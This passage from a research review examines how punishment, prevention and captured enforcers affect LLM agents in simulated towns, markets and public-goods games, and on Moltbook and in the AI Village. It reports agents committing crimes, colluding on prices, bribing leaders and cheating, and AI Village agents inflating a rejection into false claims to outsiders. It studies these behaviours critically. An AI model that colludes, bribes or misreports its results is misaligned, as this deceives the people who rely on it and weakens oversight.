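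*Law in Silico* describes a similar pattern in a simulated company town, where an agent running the company tried to get more work from three workers for less pay. When the legislature closed one loophole, the company turned to another way of exploiting the workers that the law did not yet cover.

Even a complete list would leave out some harms. Agents in CoordX World could still use permitted tools to insult one another, lie, or agree to act against a third agent. Hyland-Wood and colleagues did not measure how often agents did these things, or whether the refusals interfered with useful work.

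One of the three towns without crime still collapsed. Only three of its agents survived, and the rest died from lack of energy. Agents in several of the towns worked and earned credits but stopped spending them to recharge, as the Grok agents in the original town had done.

### Study 2: punishment compared with prevention

For Study 2, Hyland-Wood and colleagues made these deaths less likely. An agent that reached zero energy now recharged automatically if it had credits. They then compared four versions of the town, with five runs of three days each:

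- **No enforcement.** Agents could report a crime, but nothing happened to the offender.
- **Punishment with uncertain proof.** A victim or witness could report a crime, and the software decided at random whether the report succeeded. The odds matched how often police in New South Wales take legal action within 90 days: 48.6 percent for intimidation, 30 percent for punching, 21.1 percent for theft and 6.5 percent for arson.
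- **Punishment with certain proof.** The software checked each report against the record of all actions, so every report of a real crime succeeded.
- **Prevention.** The software refused every crime.

Agents had to go to the police station to report a crime. The table gives totals for all five runs and lists Anchor separately from the other nine agents. Anchor is instructed in its profile to create conflict.

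| | Crimes | By Anchor | By the other nine agents | Reports | Successful reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 152 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Punishment, uncertain proof | 267 | 249 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Punishment, certain proof | 260 | 251 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Prevention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The town without enforcement had less crime than either town with punishment, although Hyland-Wood and colleagues had predicted it would have the most. Runs under the same rules varied so much that this result doesn't show that punishment causes crime.

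| Crimes in each run | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Pair 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain proof | 21 | 68 | 46 | 67 | 65 |
| Certain proof | 123 | 89 | 13 | 33 | 2 |

The first pair had six times as many crimes with certain proof as with uncertain proof, but the last had over 30 times as many with uncertain proof, so running only one pair could have been misleading. The runs in a pair share the software's random choices, but they are only loosely matched because the language model still responds differently each time.

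The prediction for this comparison was that there would be fewer crimes with certain proof in at least three of the five pairs, and there were in exactly three. If the kind of proof made no difference, the prediction would still come true half the time.

Prevention was the only clear success, with no crimes or collapses in its five towns. Agents made only 37 attempts, compared with 191 crimes in the town without enforcement. The refusals or the prompt, which told them about the rule, may have discouraged them. But in Study 1, agents attempted more crimes when the software refused them (87) than they committed when nobody enforced anything (37). Together, the two studies don't show whether prevention makes agents less inclined to attempt crimes.

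Punishment had little chance to work in Study 2. Agents reported only 16 percent of crimes with uncertain proof and 4 percent with certain proof, because they seldom went to the police station.

In one version of the company town in *Law in Silico*, workers who sued their employer had to pay a fee and lost time at work. Workers' welfare averaged 69.6 in this version, compared with 74.7 when suing was free, and they spent more of their turns on ordinary work. Each version was run only six times and the results varied a lot, so the difference is suggestive at best.

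### Study 3: reports from anywhere

Hyland-Wood and colleagues then let agents report crimes from any location and changed no other rule. They ran the two versions with punishment five times each, for two days instead of three.

| Totals for five runs | Uncertain proof | Certain proof |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 154 | 118 |
| By Anchor | 126 | 107 |
| By the other nine agents | 28 | 11 |
| Reports | 50 | 39 |
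| Successful reports | 21 (42%) | 36 (92%) |
| Penalties followed by another crime by the same agent | 18 of 21 | 31 of 36 |

Agents now reported about a third of crimes in both versions. The three reports that failed under certain proof did not match any crime. There were fewer crimes under certain proof in four of the five pairs, which would happen by chance about 19 percent of the time.

Study 3 had no town without enforcement, so it can't show that punishment reduced crime overall. A rough comparison with Study 2 gives little sign that it did. The town without enforcement in Study 2 had 12.7 crimes a day, while the towns in Study 3 had 15.4 with uncertain proof and 11.8 with certain proof.

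Hyland-Wood and colleagues attribute the drop from 154 to 118 crimes to the other nine agents and not to Anchor, but their own figures don't support this. Under certain proof, Anchor committed 19 fewer crimes and the other nine together committed 17 fewer. Anchor's drop was only 15 percent, though, which could easily be chance, while the others' was 61 percent. The others also committed half as many crimes under certain proof in Study 2, and this repeated drop is the best evidence in these experiments that certain proof deters anyone.

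### When crime stops paying

Becker's condition, that an offense pays when the gain exceeds the expected penalty, helps explain why punishment did so little. An act of intimidation gained the offender 80, and a successful report cost it 210. If witnesses and victims report a share r of crimes, and a report succeeds with probability q, crime stops paying when

r × q × 210 ≥ 80

In Study 3, r was about 0.33. When proof was certain (q = 1), the expected cost of a crime was about 69. When proof was uncertain, q was 0.486 for intimidation, and the expected cost was about 34. In both versions, the expected gain from crime exceeded the expected cost.

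| | Certain proof | Uncertain proof |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost when agents report a third of crimes | 69 | 34 |
| Share of crimes agents must report before crime stops paying | 38% | 78% |
| Penalty needed if they report only a third | 242 | 499 |

When proof was certain, intimidation was close to unprofitable. An offender would have lost on average if agents had reported 38 percent of crimes instead of 33 percent, or if the penalty had been 242 instead of 210. Hyland-Wood and colleagues didn't test either change. Crime was still profitable in every version with punishment, so Becker's theory doesn't predict that the penalties tested would stop it, and the experiments don't refute the theory.

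Better reporting might not have been enough to deter punching. A punch also gained the attacker 80, and proof succeeded only 30 percent of the time. If the penalty was also 210, the expected penalty would have been 63, less than the gain, even if agents had reported every punch.

The arithmetic doesn't fully explain the behavior of the nine other agents. An agent that cared only about the average payoff would have kept offending under certain proof, since 69 is still less than 80, but these agents offended less. They may dislike risk or be reluctant to break rules. Suppose an agent treats breaking a rule as a loss of 20. Its total expected loss is 54 under uncertain proof, so it offends, and 89 under certain proof, so it doesn't. Any reluctance worth between about 11 and 46 would have the same effect.

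Another test casts doubt on whether agents were pursuing the reward. In Study 2, Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran some towns where influence had no effect, so agents had less to gain from crime. Crime fell in three of six pairs of runs and rose in the other three.

### The agent that kept offending

Anchor committed 90 percent of all crimes in Study 2 and 86 percent in Study 3. It also received 54 of the 57 penalties in Study 3. The median time between a penalty and the same agent's next crime was one hour, or one turn. Eight penalties were followed by no further crime, but seven of those came in the last two hours of a run, when there was little time to reoffend.

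Free-riders in Fehr and Gächter's experiment reacted very differently. Those who paid a penalty in one round usually contributed more in the next.

Anchor's profile probably explains this. It tells the agent to create conflict and describes the agent's ultimate goal as a civilization "where conflict generates complexity and growth". Influence and credits are not part of that goal. In its reasoning, Anchor treated being reported as more of the conflict it was told to seek. A penalty that reduced its influence therefore didn't make conflict less attractive, and may even have looked like progress.

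The model matters as well as the profile. In Emergence World, an agent with the same role running on Claude threw no punches, stole nothing and set no fires. CoordX World used only Grok, which Hyland-Wood and colleagues chose because the Grok town had been the worst in the original study. The results therefore come from one difficult combination of model and instructions, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that punishment might work better in a town where crime is spread across more agents.

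An experimenter could test the role of Anchor's profile by rerunning the town with one sentence of the profile changed, so that Anchor's success depends on keeping its influence high. If Anchor then stopped offending after a penalty, the earlier failure would have come from a mismatch between its goal and the punishment. If it kept offending, the model may have trouble connecting a penalty with the act that caused it.

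### Retaliation against reporters

Punishment that depends on reports could also endanger the agents who make them. Under uncertain proof, offenders in Study 2 committed 28 crimes against agents who had successfully reported them; under certain proof, they committed 33. In Study 3, the corresponding numbers were 15 and 17. Hyland-Wood and colleagues interpret these crimes as retribution.

The counts alone don't establish a motive. Crimes against reporters made up between 10 and 14 percent of all crimes in each version. If Anchor had picked victims at random, each of the other nine agents would have suffered about 11 percent of its crimes. An agent may also report Anchor because Anchor often targets it, and Anchor may then keep targeting that agent for the same reason as before. To detect retaliation, researchers would need to compare how often Anchor targeted an agent before and after that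 agent's report.

The figures show that a successful report didn't protect the agent who made it. Prevention avoids this problem because the software blocks the crime without needing a report.

Keeping punishers anonymous would make retaliation harder, but it doesn't solve every problem with punishment. Ng and Shen made the costly sanctions in their market anonymous, and that arrangement still came last.

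### Punishment that doesn't wait for a report

Punishment has worked better where software detects violations. *Institutional AI* tested this with pairs of agents that ran competing firms and were instructed to maximize profit. In each round, both firms decided how much of two products to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The agents could not communicate, but they could keep prices high if each specialized in a different product.

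The experiment compared firms under no rules, firms with a written ban on collusion in their prompts, and firms under a system that monitored production and punished signs of collusion. The penalties rose from a warning to fines of 35, 75 and then 100 percent of a round's profit, and finally to suspension from the market. Each version had 90 runs, using three models and every pairing of them.

| | Runs with severe collusion | Average severity for two firms on Grok-4 Fast (0 to 4) |
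|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% | 3.2 |
| Written ban | 44.4% | 2.4 |
| Automatic punishment | 5.6% | 1.5 |

A Grok model can therefore respond to punishment. Here a fine directly reduced the profit that the agents had been told to maximize, and detection did not depend on a victim complaining. The software issued 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one warning or penalty, so the agents often experienced enforcement.

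Before each decision, the agents received a notice with their current status and advice on how to get back into good standing. This notice may have worked as an instruction and accounted for some of the effect. The system also checked for the same production patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion, so firms could have learned to avoid those patterns while still keeping prices above competitive levels.

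Ng and Shen's market gave a similar result. Its automatic regulator acted against agents that, for example, cheated in more than 40 percent of their recent trades. Under the regulator, honest agents earned about as much in the last 50 rounds as in the first 50, even though cheats had joined by then. Under the court, which relied on complaints, honest agents' earnings fell by 8 percent between the first 50 rounds and the last 50.

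This is weak evidence because each version was run only once, but it fits the arithmetic from CoordX World. An automatic system that catches every violation raises r to 1. In CoordX World, the expected loss from intimidation would then have been 210 with certain proof and 102 with uncertain proof, both above the gain of 80. The software already recorded every crime, so Hyland-Wood and colleagues could have punished offenders without waiting for reports. They did not try this, though it would have been a fairer test of whether punishment can replace prevention.

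### Threats and actual penalties

*Law in Silico* found a much stronger effect of punishment on single decisions. Researchers gave a model descriptions of 10,000 invented people, with details such as age, income and drug use, and asked what each would do in a tempting situation. In one scene, the person sees a luxury handbag in a shop window and can steal it, borrow money or walk away. In another, the person can hit a stranger with a bottle, and in a third, the person can sell sex.

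Some of the prompts also described the likely punishment, at one of six levels from no legal consequences to more than seven years in prison. When Qwen 2.5 72B simulated people from one developed country, about 1 percent stole the handbag if the prompt didn't mention punishment. Thefts rose sharply when the prompt said there would be no consequences, and fell as the punishment became harsher. No one stole the bag when they expected one to two years in prison or worse. The other two offenses followed the same pattern.

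These results are easy to reconcile with Anchor's behavior because the model's task was to simulate a person's decision. A model can correctly predict how fear of prison affects people's choices even if penalties don't affect its own. None of the simulated people was caught or had a chance to reoffend. The penalty levels also mixed severity with certainty, since a prompt that rules out consequences removes any chance of punishment.

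The nine other agents in CoordX World may also have been responding to what they read. They received only three penalties in total across all ten runs of Study 3, so personal experience of punishment can hardly explain why they behaved better under certain proof. They may have learned from Anchor's penalties, but the prompt is a simpler explanation. Under certain proof, the agents read that "a reported crime is always proven", while under uncertain proof they read only that a report might be proven.

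Hyland-Wood and colleagues recognize that they can't separate the effect of the proof from the effect of this sentence. One way to separate them would be to promise certain proof in the prompt but decide reports at random, which would mean lying to the agents. If crime stayed low, the promise alone would be enough, at least until agents noticed that reports were failing.

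## Experiments in which the enforcer cheats or withdraws

In their fourth study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues told every agent that the town's software blocked crimes and that a reported crime would be proven from the record. This was false in five of the runs, where the organization that ran the town let its own agents commit crimes and rejected every complaint about them.

### A town run by one of its members

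Study 4 divided the ten agents among three organizations. Organizations A and B had three agents each, and Organization C had four, including Anchor, the agent with instructions to create conflict. Each agent could see which organization the others belonged to. The rebuilt town kept its rules from Study 3, except that the software now blocked attempted crimes as well as punishing any that got through.

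In half the runs, C hosted the town and ruled on every action and complaint. The other half had no host, and each organization checked every action for itself. C was honest in five runs of each kind and dishonest in the other five. Each run lasted two days.

The researchers scripted the cheating, so no agent chose it. C exempted its own agents from the rules, kept their crimes out of the record and falsely accused agents from the other organizations. It still enforced the rules properly against A and B.

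| Totals for five runs | Crimes | Refused attempts | False accusations upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest host | 0 | 69 | none made |
| Dishonest host | 71 | 6 | 55 of 55 |
| Every organization checks, all honest | 0 | 88 | none made |
| Every organization checks, C dishonest | 0 | 129 | 0 of 55 |

The dishonest host also rejected all 42 complaints, and each false accusation brought a penalty for an innocent agent.

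Agents attempted about as many crimes under the dishonest host as under the honest one. The honest host refused 69 attempts, while the dishonest host refused only 6 of 77, so the main effect of capturing the host was that more attempts succeeded.

Anchor committed all 71 crimes, 39 of them against members of its own organization. If it had picked its victims at random, only about 24 of the crimes would have been against its own side, so Anchor did not favor that side, even though the host was partisan.

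### How the victims responded

Hyland-Wood and colleagues predicted that agents in A and B would stop complaining once they saw that complaints had no effect. Instead, these agents filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second. Crimes against them also rose, from 11 to 21, but much more slowly than complaints. Complaints could outnumber crimes because witnesses could complain as well as victims.

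The second prediction was that A and B would retaliate against C's agents. A and B attempted 5 crimes against those agents under the dishonest host and 6 under the honest one. No one proposed expelling an agent of C either, although expelling Anchor would have ended the crime. Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that the failed institution "did not change the agents that it failed".

The institution's failure clearly exposed agents to harm, and there is no sign that it led the victims to offend. But the experiment gave them little opportunity or reason to do so, because the host still refused every crime that agents in A and B attempted. An agent that responds only to deterrence would have behaved the same way.

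The three other agents in C are a better test because they could have committed crimes freely, and they committed none in five runs. But their prompt said that the software would refuse crimes, and they could discover the exemption only by trying to commit one. They might also have committed few crimes anyway. At the rate in Study 3 when proof was certain, any three agents other than Anchor would have committed only about four crimes across five runs.

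The prompt may also explain the complaints. An agent whose prompt states every hour that reported crimes are proven has a reason to keep reporting, even after its own reports fail. An experimenter could test this by removing that statement or replacing it with a published count of complaints filed and upheld.

We can infer little about this particular host from the lack of expulsions, because no one proposed expelling C's agents in the honest runs either. Two days may also be too short for agents to recognize a pattern of false rulings and organize against it.

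### When every organization checks

Under the other arrangement, an action took effect only if every organization except the acting agent's own agreed that it was valid. A complaint succeeded only if every organization except the accused agent's own could confirm the crime. C's approval of its own agents' crimes therefore had no effect, and C could not convict an innocent agent of A without B's agreement. The same cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions.

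These results follow from the design, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues treated them as checks that the software worked. The results show that this kind of verification can protect agents without making them behave better. In one run with a dishonest C, the software blocked 93 attempted crimes.

The protection also has limits that the experiment didn't test. If B joined C in cheating, the two could convict an innocent agent of A. Requiring every other organization to approve an action helps prevent capture, but it also makes the system more vulnerable to deadlock, because a single dishonest organization could block its rivals' lawful actions. An honest host prevented all crime without that risk, so shared checking is worth the risk mainly when the parties have reason to distrust the host.

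### A corrupt court in the company town

Victims responded differently to corruption in *Law in Silico*, the simulation of a company and its three workers. In the corrupt version, any ruling or new law that favored the workers had a 70 percent chance of being reversed in the company's favor. The researchers ran this version and an honest one six times each, for four simulated months.

In the corrupt version, workers filed an average of 3.7 lawsuits per run, compared with 7 in the honest version. The company used the courts to suppress the workers, filing an average of 4.3 lawsuits per run, compared with 0.8 in the honest version. As their treatment got worse, the workers turned to protest and sabotage.

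In all three versions of the simulation, workers used force or protest when the courts could not help them. In the version with no legal system, they also went on strike and damaged company property. In the honest version, which began without laws, they protested at first, then relied more on lawsuits once the legislature began to pass protections in the second month.

This is some of the clearest evidence that a broken institution can lead its victims to break rules. But corruption also made the company exploit workers more aggressively from the start, so the workers may have been responding more to lower pay and longer hours than to the court itself. An experimenter could separate these effects by holding the company's conduct fixed and corrupting only the rulings.

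Unlike the agents in CoordX World, the workers had an obvious opponent and a direct financial interest, and no software blocked their strikes. A model playing an exploited worker may also be following the many stories about strikes in its training text.

### An enforcer that takes payments

Payments can also corrupt an enforcer. *When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) studies this in 4,320 public goods games. In each game, five agents running on the same model played for 15 rounds with 10 points a round, and one of them was a permanent leader who could fine the others. In some games the agents could also send points to each other, including the leader. Accepting a payment did not oblige the leader to be lenient.

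Leaders running on GPT-5.6 Luna were lenient anyway. The table shows their average fines for agents who contributed nothing, and how much members' contributions fell when the game allowed payments. In the version with disclosure, everyone could see past contributions, offers to the leader, the leader's decisions and fines.

| Leader's instructions | Fine if the free-rider offered nothing | Fine if it offered a payment | Change in contributions | Change with disclosure |
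|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize own earnings | 7.7 | 1.8 | −16.5% | −39.3% |
| Also maximize the group's earnings | 2.1 | 0.4 | −15.2% | −29.6% |
| Put the group's earnings first | 2.3 | 0.7 | not significant | −23.8% |

The fines in the table come from games without disclosure.

A small payment could be enough to make free-riding worthwhile. In another version, one scripted agent contributed nothing and offered the leader one point every round. Leaders told to maximize their own earnings fined free-riders who offered nothing an average of 6.5 points, and those who offered one point an average of 1.2. Suppose each contributed point returns half a point to the agent that contributed it, the middle of the three rates that Baltaji and Varshney tested. An agent that contributes all 10 points gets 5 back. If it keeps them and pays the average fine, it has only 3.5 left. But if it keeps them and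 offers the leader one point, it has 7.8 left after the payment and the smaller fine, which is more than it would get by contributing.

The agents seem to have learned this during the game. Members who offered a payment and escaped a fine then free-rode and offered again in at least 75 percent of cases. When the leader refused the offer, members contributed 1.2 to 2.9 points more in the next round.

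In groups on Claude Haiku 5.5, by contrast, members rarely tried to pay the leader, and those who did got no leniency. Contributions still fell by 16 percent under leaders told to maximize their own earnings, and these leaders also imposed heavier fines. Under the other two kinds of leader, the option to pay did not significantly change the group's earnings.

Baltaji and Varshney decided which groups could make payments and ran 20 games for every combination of settings, so their experiment is better evidence of cause than a comparison of different towns. However, the payments may also have lowered contributions because agents could give each other points they might otherwise have put into the pot. Free-riding breaks no rule in this game, so the experiment measures a loss of cooperation more directly than a rise in misconduct.

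Disclosure made the scripted free-rider more damaging. Baltaji and Varshney calculated how much the group would lose from that agent's missing contribution alone, then measured the loss beyond that. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the extra loss was 2 to 9 percentage points without disclosure and 11 to 17 with it. One likely reason is that disclosure let other members see a free-rider pay a point and escape punishment. If agents contribute because they expect enforcement, publishing an enforcer's bad record can weaken that expectation.

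### Groups without an enforcer

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared groups with and without a manager who could punish and reward. Five agents played the public goods game for 20 rounds with 20 tokens each. Grok 3 agents contributed more than zero tokens, which the paper counts as cooperating, 16 percent of the time without a manager and 100 percent of the time with one.

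Most of that increase may come from communication rather than enforcement. Agents could talk to each other in the managed groups but not in the 16 percent group. In a separate test without a manager, letting Grok agents talk raised cooperation to 95 percent. Qwen Plus agents cooperated 62 percent of the time when they could talk, which is within the 56 to 76 percent range they reached with a manager.

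A fairer comparison used groups of five different models that could all talk. With an elected manager, every mix cooperated at least 99 percent of the time. Without one, cooperation fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in each mix that included Qwen and by half a point in the mix without it. In mixes with both Qwen and Grok, those two models' contributions fell towards zero by the last round.

If one agent in five never contributed, a group's contribution rate would fall by 20 points, so these two models could account for the whole decline. Both also free-rode when they played silently with copies of themselves. This suggests that the lack of a manager mostly let uncooperative models free-ride and did little to make the others uncooperative. But each setup had only five runs, and the managed and unmanaged groups were separate, so no group lost a manager it had already had.

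A bad enforcer may lead agents to contribute less without making them stop cooperating. Four Claude agents contributed 10 tokens each under a Qwen manager, compared with almost 20 under a Claude or Grok manager, but they always contributed something.

Groups also seldom removed their managers. Single-model groups kept the incumbent in all 27 elections, and mixed-model groups replaced theirs in 4 of 48. Challengers split the opposing votes, so an incumbent could win without majority support. Elections were therefore a weak safeguard against a captured enforcer in these groups.

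### Traffic officers who come and go

*PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) put police officers into a simulated town with traffic rules. It compared plain agents, which had memory and planning, with agents that followed a procedure for deciding when to break a rule. In one scenario, eight agents had to escape a fire in a café, with or without officers on the route. In another, two agents who were late for a meeting saw scripted pedestrians cross against a red light. No officer was present on the first day, and on the second an officer stood nearby without giving instructions.

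| Agents running on GPT-4o | Plain agents | Special procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Broke traffic rules to escape the fire, no officers | 12% | 81% |
| Broke unrelated rules during the fire | 31% | 2% |
| Obeyed officers during the fire | 16% | 94% |
| Copied the jaywalkers, no officer | 58% | 4% |
| Copied the jaywalkers, officer nearby | 42% | 2% |

The right-hand column mostly shows that the procedure worked as written. It scores how justified a violation would be, and the agent must comply if the score is below its personal threshold. Under the instructions, lateness and other people's behavior don't justify a violation, so the agents hardly ever copied jaywalkers. The instructions also give the agent a higher risk score the closer an officer is, which helps explain why agents broke rules far less often near an officer (5 percent) than far away (65 percent). When Yehia and colleagues removed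 the threshold, jaywalking rose from 4 to 39 percent.

The return to compliance also followed from the design of the special procedure, which allows violations only in response to a present danger. By the morning after the fire, the danger had passed, so the procedure required agents to comply even if every officer had left. Agents using it broke traffic rules between 3 and 9 percent of the time, whether or not officers had been there the day before. Yehia and colleagues present deterrence that lasts after officers withdraw as a feature of their model, but they found no such effect.

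The plain agents are better evidence of how language models behave without such rules. They jaywalked less with an officer nearby, which is modest evidence that a visible enforcer restrains them. However, the officer always came on the second day, so the drop could also reflect what the agents remembered from the first. Reversing the order in half of the runs would control for this and also test what happens when an officer leaves. The plain agents' low rate of violations during the fire doesn't show respect for the law, because many of them hardly reacted to it and carried on with their plans.

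### When an incentive stops midway

Gupta and colleagues switched off punishment midway, but only for programmed agents. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) tested the reverse case with language models, removing an incentive to misbehave. The researchers rewarded pairs of agents for colluding, then stopped the reward without telling them.

Pairs running on GPT-6-Luna still colluded in 78 percent of episodes, compared with 83 percent when the reward continued. Pairs on a DeepSeek model and a Gemini model colluded every time, whether or not the reward continued. The agents still had an instruction to seek the reward, which may have kept them trying. When the researchers removed that instruction as well, GPT-6-Luna pairs colluded in 59 percent of episodes.

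If agents respond to enforcement in the same way, those that learned to follow the rules under a working enforcer might keep following them for a while after it withdraws. Agents that learned to break the rules under a captured enforcer might also continue after an honest one replaces it. How long either effect lasts would probably depend on whether the agents notice the change. A free-rider may notice within a single round that it is no longer fined, but an agent that never breaks the rules can't detect the change this way because it wouldn't have been fined anyway.

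## Observations of deployed agents that share few institutions

Agents have also begun to interact outside experiments, in places with few formal rules. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents. The AI Village is a group of agents from several developers that has worked together for more than a year. Project Deal was a week-long market in which agents traded their owners' belongings. Nobody in these cases removed a working institution to see what would happen, so they are weaker evidence about cause than the experiments.

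| | Institutions present | Missing or not working | Bad conduct recorded | Before-and-after comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook | Posting limits, votes, reputation scores | Votes and scores did not penalize harmful posts | Scams, spam, manipulation | Around several rule changes, with no control group |
| AI Village | Human operator, activity logs, group votes | Agents ignored records and overrode corrections | False claims to outsiders | None |
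| Project Deal | Employer, known owners, supervised payment | No failure reported | Invented personal details | None |

### Votes and rules on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in January 2026 and works much like Reddit. Agents post in topic communities, comment and vote, and each has a reputation score called karma. They typically run on OpenClaw, free software that keeps an agent active on its owner's computer. The agent regularly fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it.

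Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook over 40 days for *Form Without Function*. Moltbook had a reputation system, but it was ineffective. Posts received 3.2 million upvotes and only 19,340 downvotes, so downvotes made up about 0.6 percent of votes, compared with 10 to 20 percent on Reddit. The agent with the most karma had made four posts.

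An automated classifier labeled 27.6 percent of a sample of 2.5 million posts and comments as toxic, manipulative or malicious. Ten accounts produced a fifth of this material. They met less disapproval than the average author, with 368 upvotes for every downvote compared with about 190. The 27.6 percent is a loose measure of misconduct because most of it is "manipulative" content, a category that includes anti-human rhetoric and so could cover a story about a robot uprising. The malicious category, which includes scams and privacy leaks, made up 7.2 percent of the sample.

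Moltbook's operators changed the agents' instructions several times during the study, which allows some before-and-after comparisons.

| Change in 2026 | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 8: limits on an agent's first day | Actions per new agent | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| February 14: ban on promoting cryptocurrency in the main community | Cryptocurrency posts there per day | 24,055 | 4,167 |
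| February 25: puzzle before a post becomes visible, and looser rules on following | Posts flagged as spam | 8.3% | 15.6% |
| About March 1: new checklist that discourages needless posts | Posts per day | 33,868 | 17,616 |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits work and that agents ignore soft guidance until it becomes a step in the checklist. The evidence for hard limits is weaker than it looks in the table. After February 8, new agents averaged 3.6 posts on their first day despite a limit of three. Comments also collapsed across the platform that week, which would have reduced new agents' activity even without the limit. After the cryptocurrency ban, posts on other subjects in the main community fell by about 79 percent, almost as much as posts about cryptocurrency.

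The March change was only an instruction in the agents' checklist, yet posts fell by half. The same checklist told agents to upvote whatever they enjoyed, but the share of comments with upvotes rose only from 4.4 to 4.8 percent. A checklist rule may help, but it doesn't guarantee that agents will follow it.

### Whether agents correct one another

Agents without effective votes could still restrain each other by objecting. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) searched 39,026 posts for language that might prompt another agent to act, such as "run", "must" or "how to", and found it in 18.4 percent. Comments on these posts were more likely to contain a warning than comments on other posts. Manik and Wang see this as an early form of norm enforcement.

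Most of the posts with instructions went unchallenged. The data contain only 5,712 comments, so at least 85 percent of all posts had no recorded comment. The keyword search can't distinguish dangerous commands from harmless instructions such as recipes, and Manik and Wang didn't know whether any agent carried out the instructions.

Objections on Moltbook rarely led to a correction. *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared five Moltbook communities with similar ones on Reddit, using Reddit comments from before language models were common. When someone challenged a comment, its author returned to the discussion 40.9 percent of the time on Reddit and 1.2 percent of the time on Moltbook. The author returned and addressed the substance of the challenge in 34.4 percent of a sample of Reddit cases, but in only 4 of 1,005 on Moltbook.

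Some of the gap between Moltbook and Reddit in how often challenges drew any reply comes from how Zhang and colleagues identified challenges. They searched for phrases such as "that's wrong", and only 22 percent of the matches on Moltbook were real challenges, compared with 66 percent on Reddit. Correcting for this reduces the gap from about 33-fold to 11-fold.

The agents may not have seen the criticism, in which case their failure to correct themselves wasn't a refusal. Zhang and colleagues gave the same challenges to four models and varied what each model could see. GPT-5.4 responded with a clarification, concession or similar repair 40.9 percent of the time when it saw the challenge, but only 7.8 percent when the challenge's text was hidden. During the period they studied, Moltbook's checklist had no step for reading replies.

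When Moltbook made answering replies the top priority in March, authors did not take part in more of their own threads over the next four days than they had before. That may have been too short a time for a change to appear. Some owners also discourage such exchanges. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces a rules file that instructs an agent to disengage if another agent challenges it, so if that agent went silent, it would be obeying its owner.

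Agents that do object may lack the means to stop an offender. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on mathematics problems. Some learned to cheat, and the cheating spread suddenly through the group. Other agents tried to counter it but lacked the tools.

### How much of Moltbook was human

Human involvement makes it hard to treat behavior on Moltbook as the agents' own. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reports that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, and that a security flaw let people post as any agent. Li examined the timing of posts, since an agent on a schedule should post at regular intervals. Of the 9,838 agents with enough posts to classify, 15.3 percent looked autonomous and 54.8 percent human-influenced. None of the six viral phenomena Li traced, which included an invented religion,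 began with a clearly autonomous agent.

Irregular posting times don't reliably show that a human is directing an agent. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active long-lasting agents posted irregularly, but many posted in bursts less than a second apart, which suggests scripts, though a person still had to write or start them. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners can configure agents for spam or manipulation, so a harmful post may not reflect the agent's own intent.

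Moltbook's weak institutions may therefore have attracted people who wanted to misbehave, without making any model more willing to do so. Moderation also changed what researchers saw. Four coordinated accounts produced about 32 percent of all comments until the platform intervened, and their share then fell to 0.5 percent. The drop is good evidence that an operator can suppress a bot farm, but it doesn't show that ordinary agents respond to the threat of punishment.

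### Records and votes in the AI Village

The AI Village has a known operator, the research project AI Digest, and humans can step in. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes 27 agents that work eight hours a day on goals such as reducing poverty. They share a group chat, and each agent keeps a memory file, which it summarizes when the file gets too long.

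The agents wrote onboarding guides, histories and lists of lessons but seldom used them. They didn't direct newcomers to the guides, and they rediscovered lessons they had already written down. They broke no rules, so this is incompetence rather than misconduct, but it limits what a reputation system could achieve among them.

The agents also misused a vote. They were building a computer game together, and a daily die roll secretly made some of them saboteurs who had to hide a reference to an egg in the code. The group voted out GPT-5 after a DeepSeek agent mistook badly indented code for a secret message. The group also voted out Claude Code, which had had a technical failure. A human administrator explained the failure the next day, but the agents did not reverse their decision, and one recorded that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

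These look like honest mistakes, but a captured enforcer could have done the same harm to the innocent agents. Rehm's agents almost never voted to expel anyone, perhaps because expulsion threatened survival there but was part of a game here.

Good records didn't always settle disputes either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revealed in the public chat that it was a saboteur, then denied saying so. Another agent produced the timestamped log, but the group still came to doubt the evidence. The game called for deception, so the denial is poor evidence of misconduct. But the other agents' response shows that a log is little use if agents give more weight to a confident denial.

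The most serious conduct Kozobarich describes affected people outside the Village. The agents built an online tool for checking whether someone qualifies for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automated rejection. The agents recorded this as support and exaggerated it further over time, eventually telling other organizations that Heifer was using the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

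Each summary could have dropped some of the doubt and left the next agent with a stronger claim, without any agent deciding to lie. The people who received the messages were misinformed whether the cause was dishonesty or poor memory. In either case, a rule requiring another agent to check such claims against the original email could have stopped them.

When the agents raised money for Doctors Without Borders, they were much more careful. They used an official donation page and published a progress tracker. On day 371, one of the agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reported $115 from three supporters. Kozobarich argues that the agents put too much effort into proving their honesty and too little into finding donors, though a rule against contacting strangers also held them back.

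That rule could provide the before-and-after test that the Village lacks. AgentWiki's *AI Village* reports that one agent sent the programmer Rob Pike an unsolicited thank-you email, and researchers could count such emails before and after the rule took effect. AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* page advertises grants for analyzing the Village's data.

### A market among colleagues

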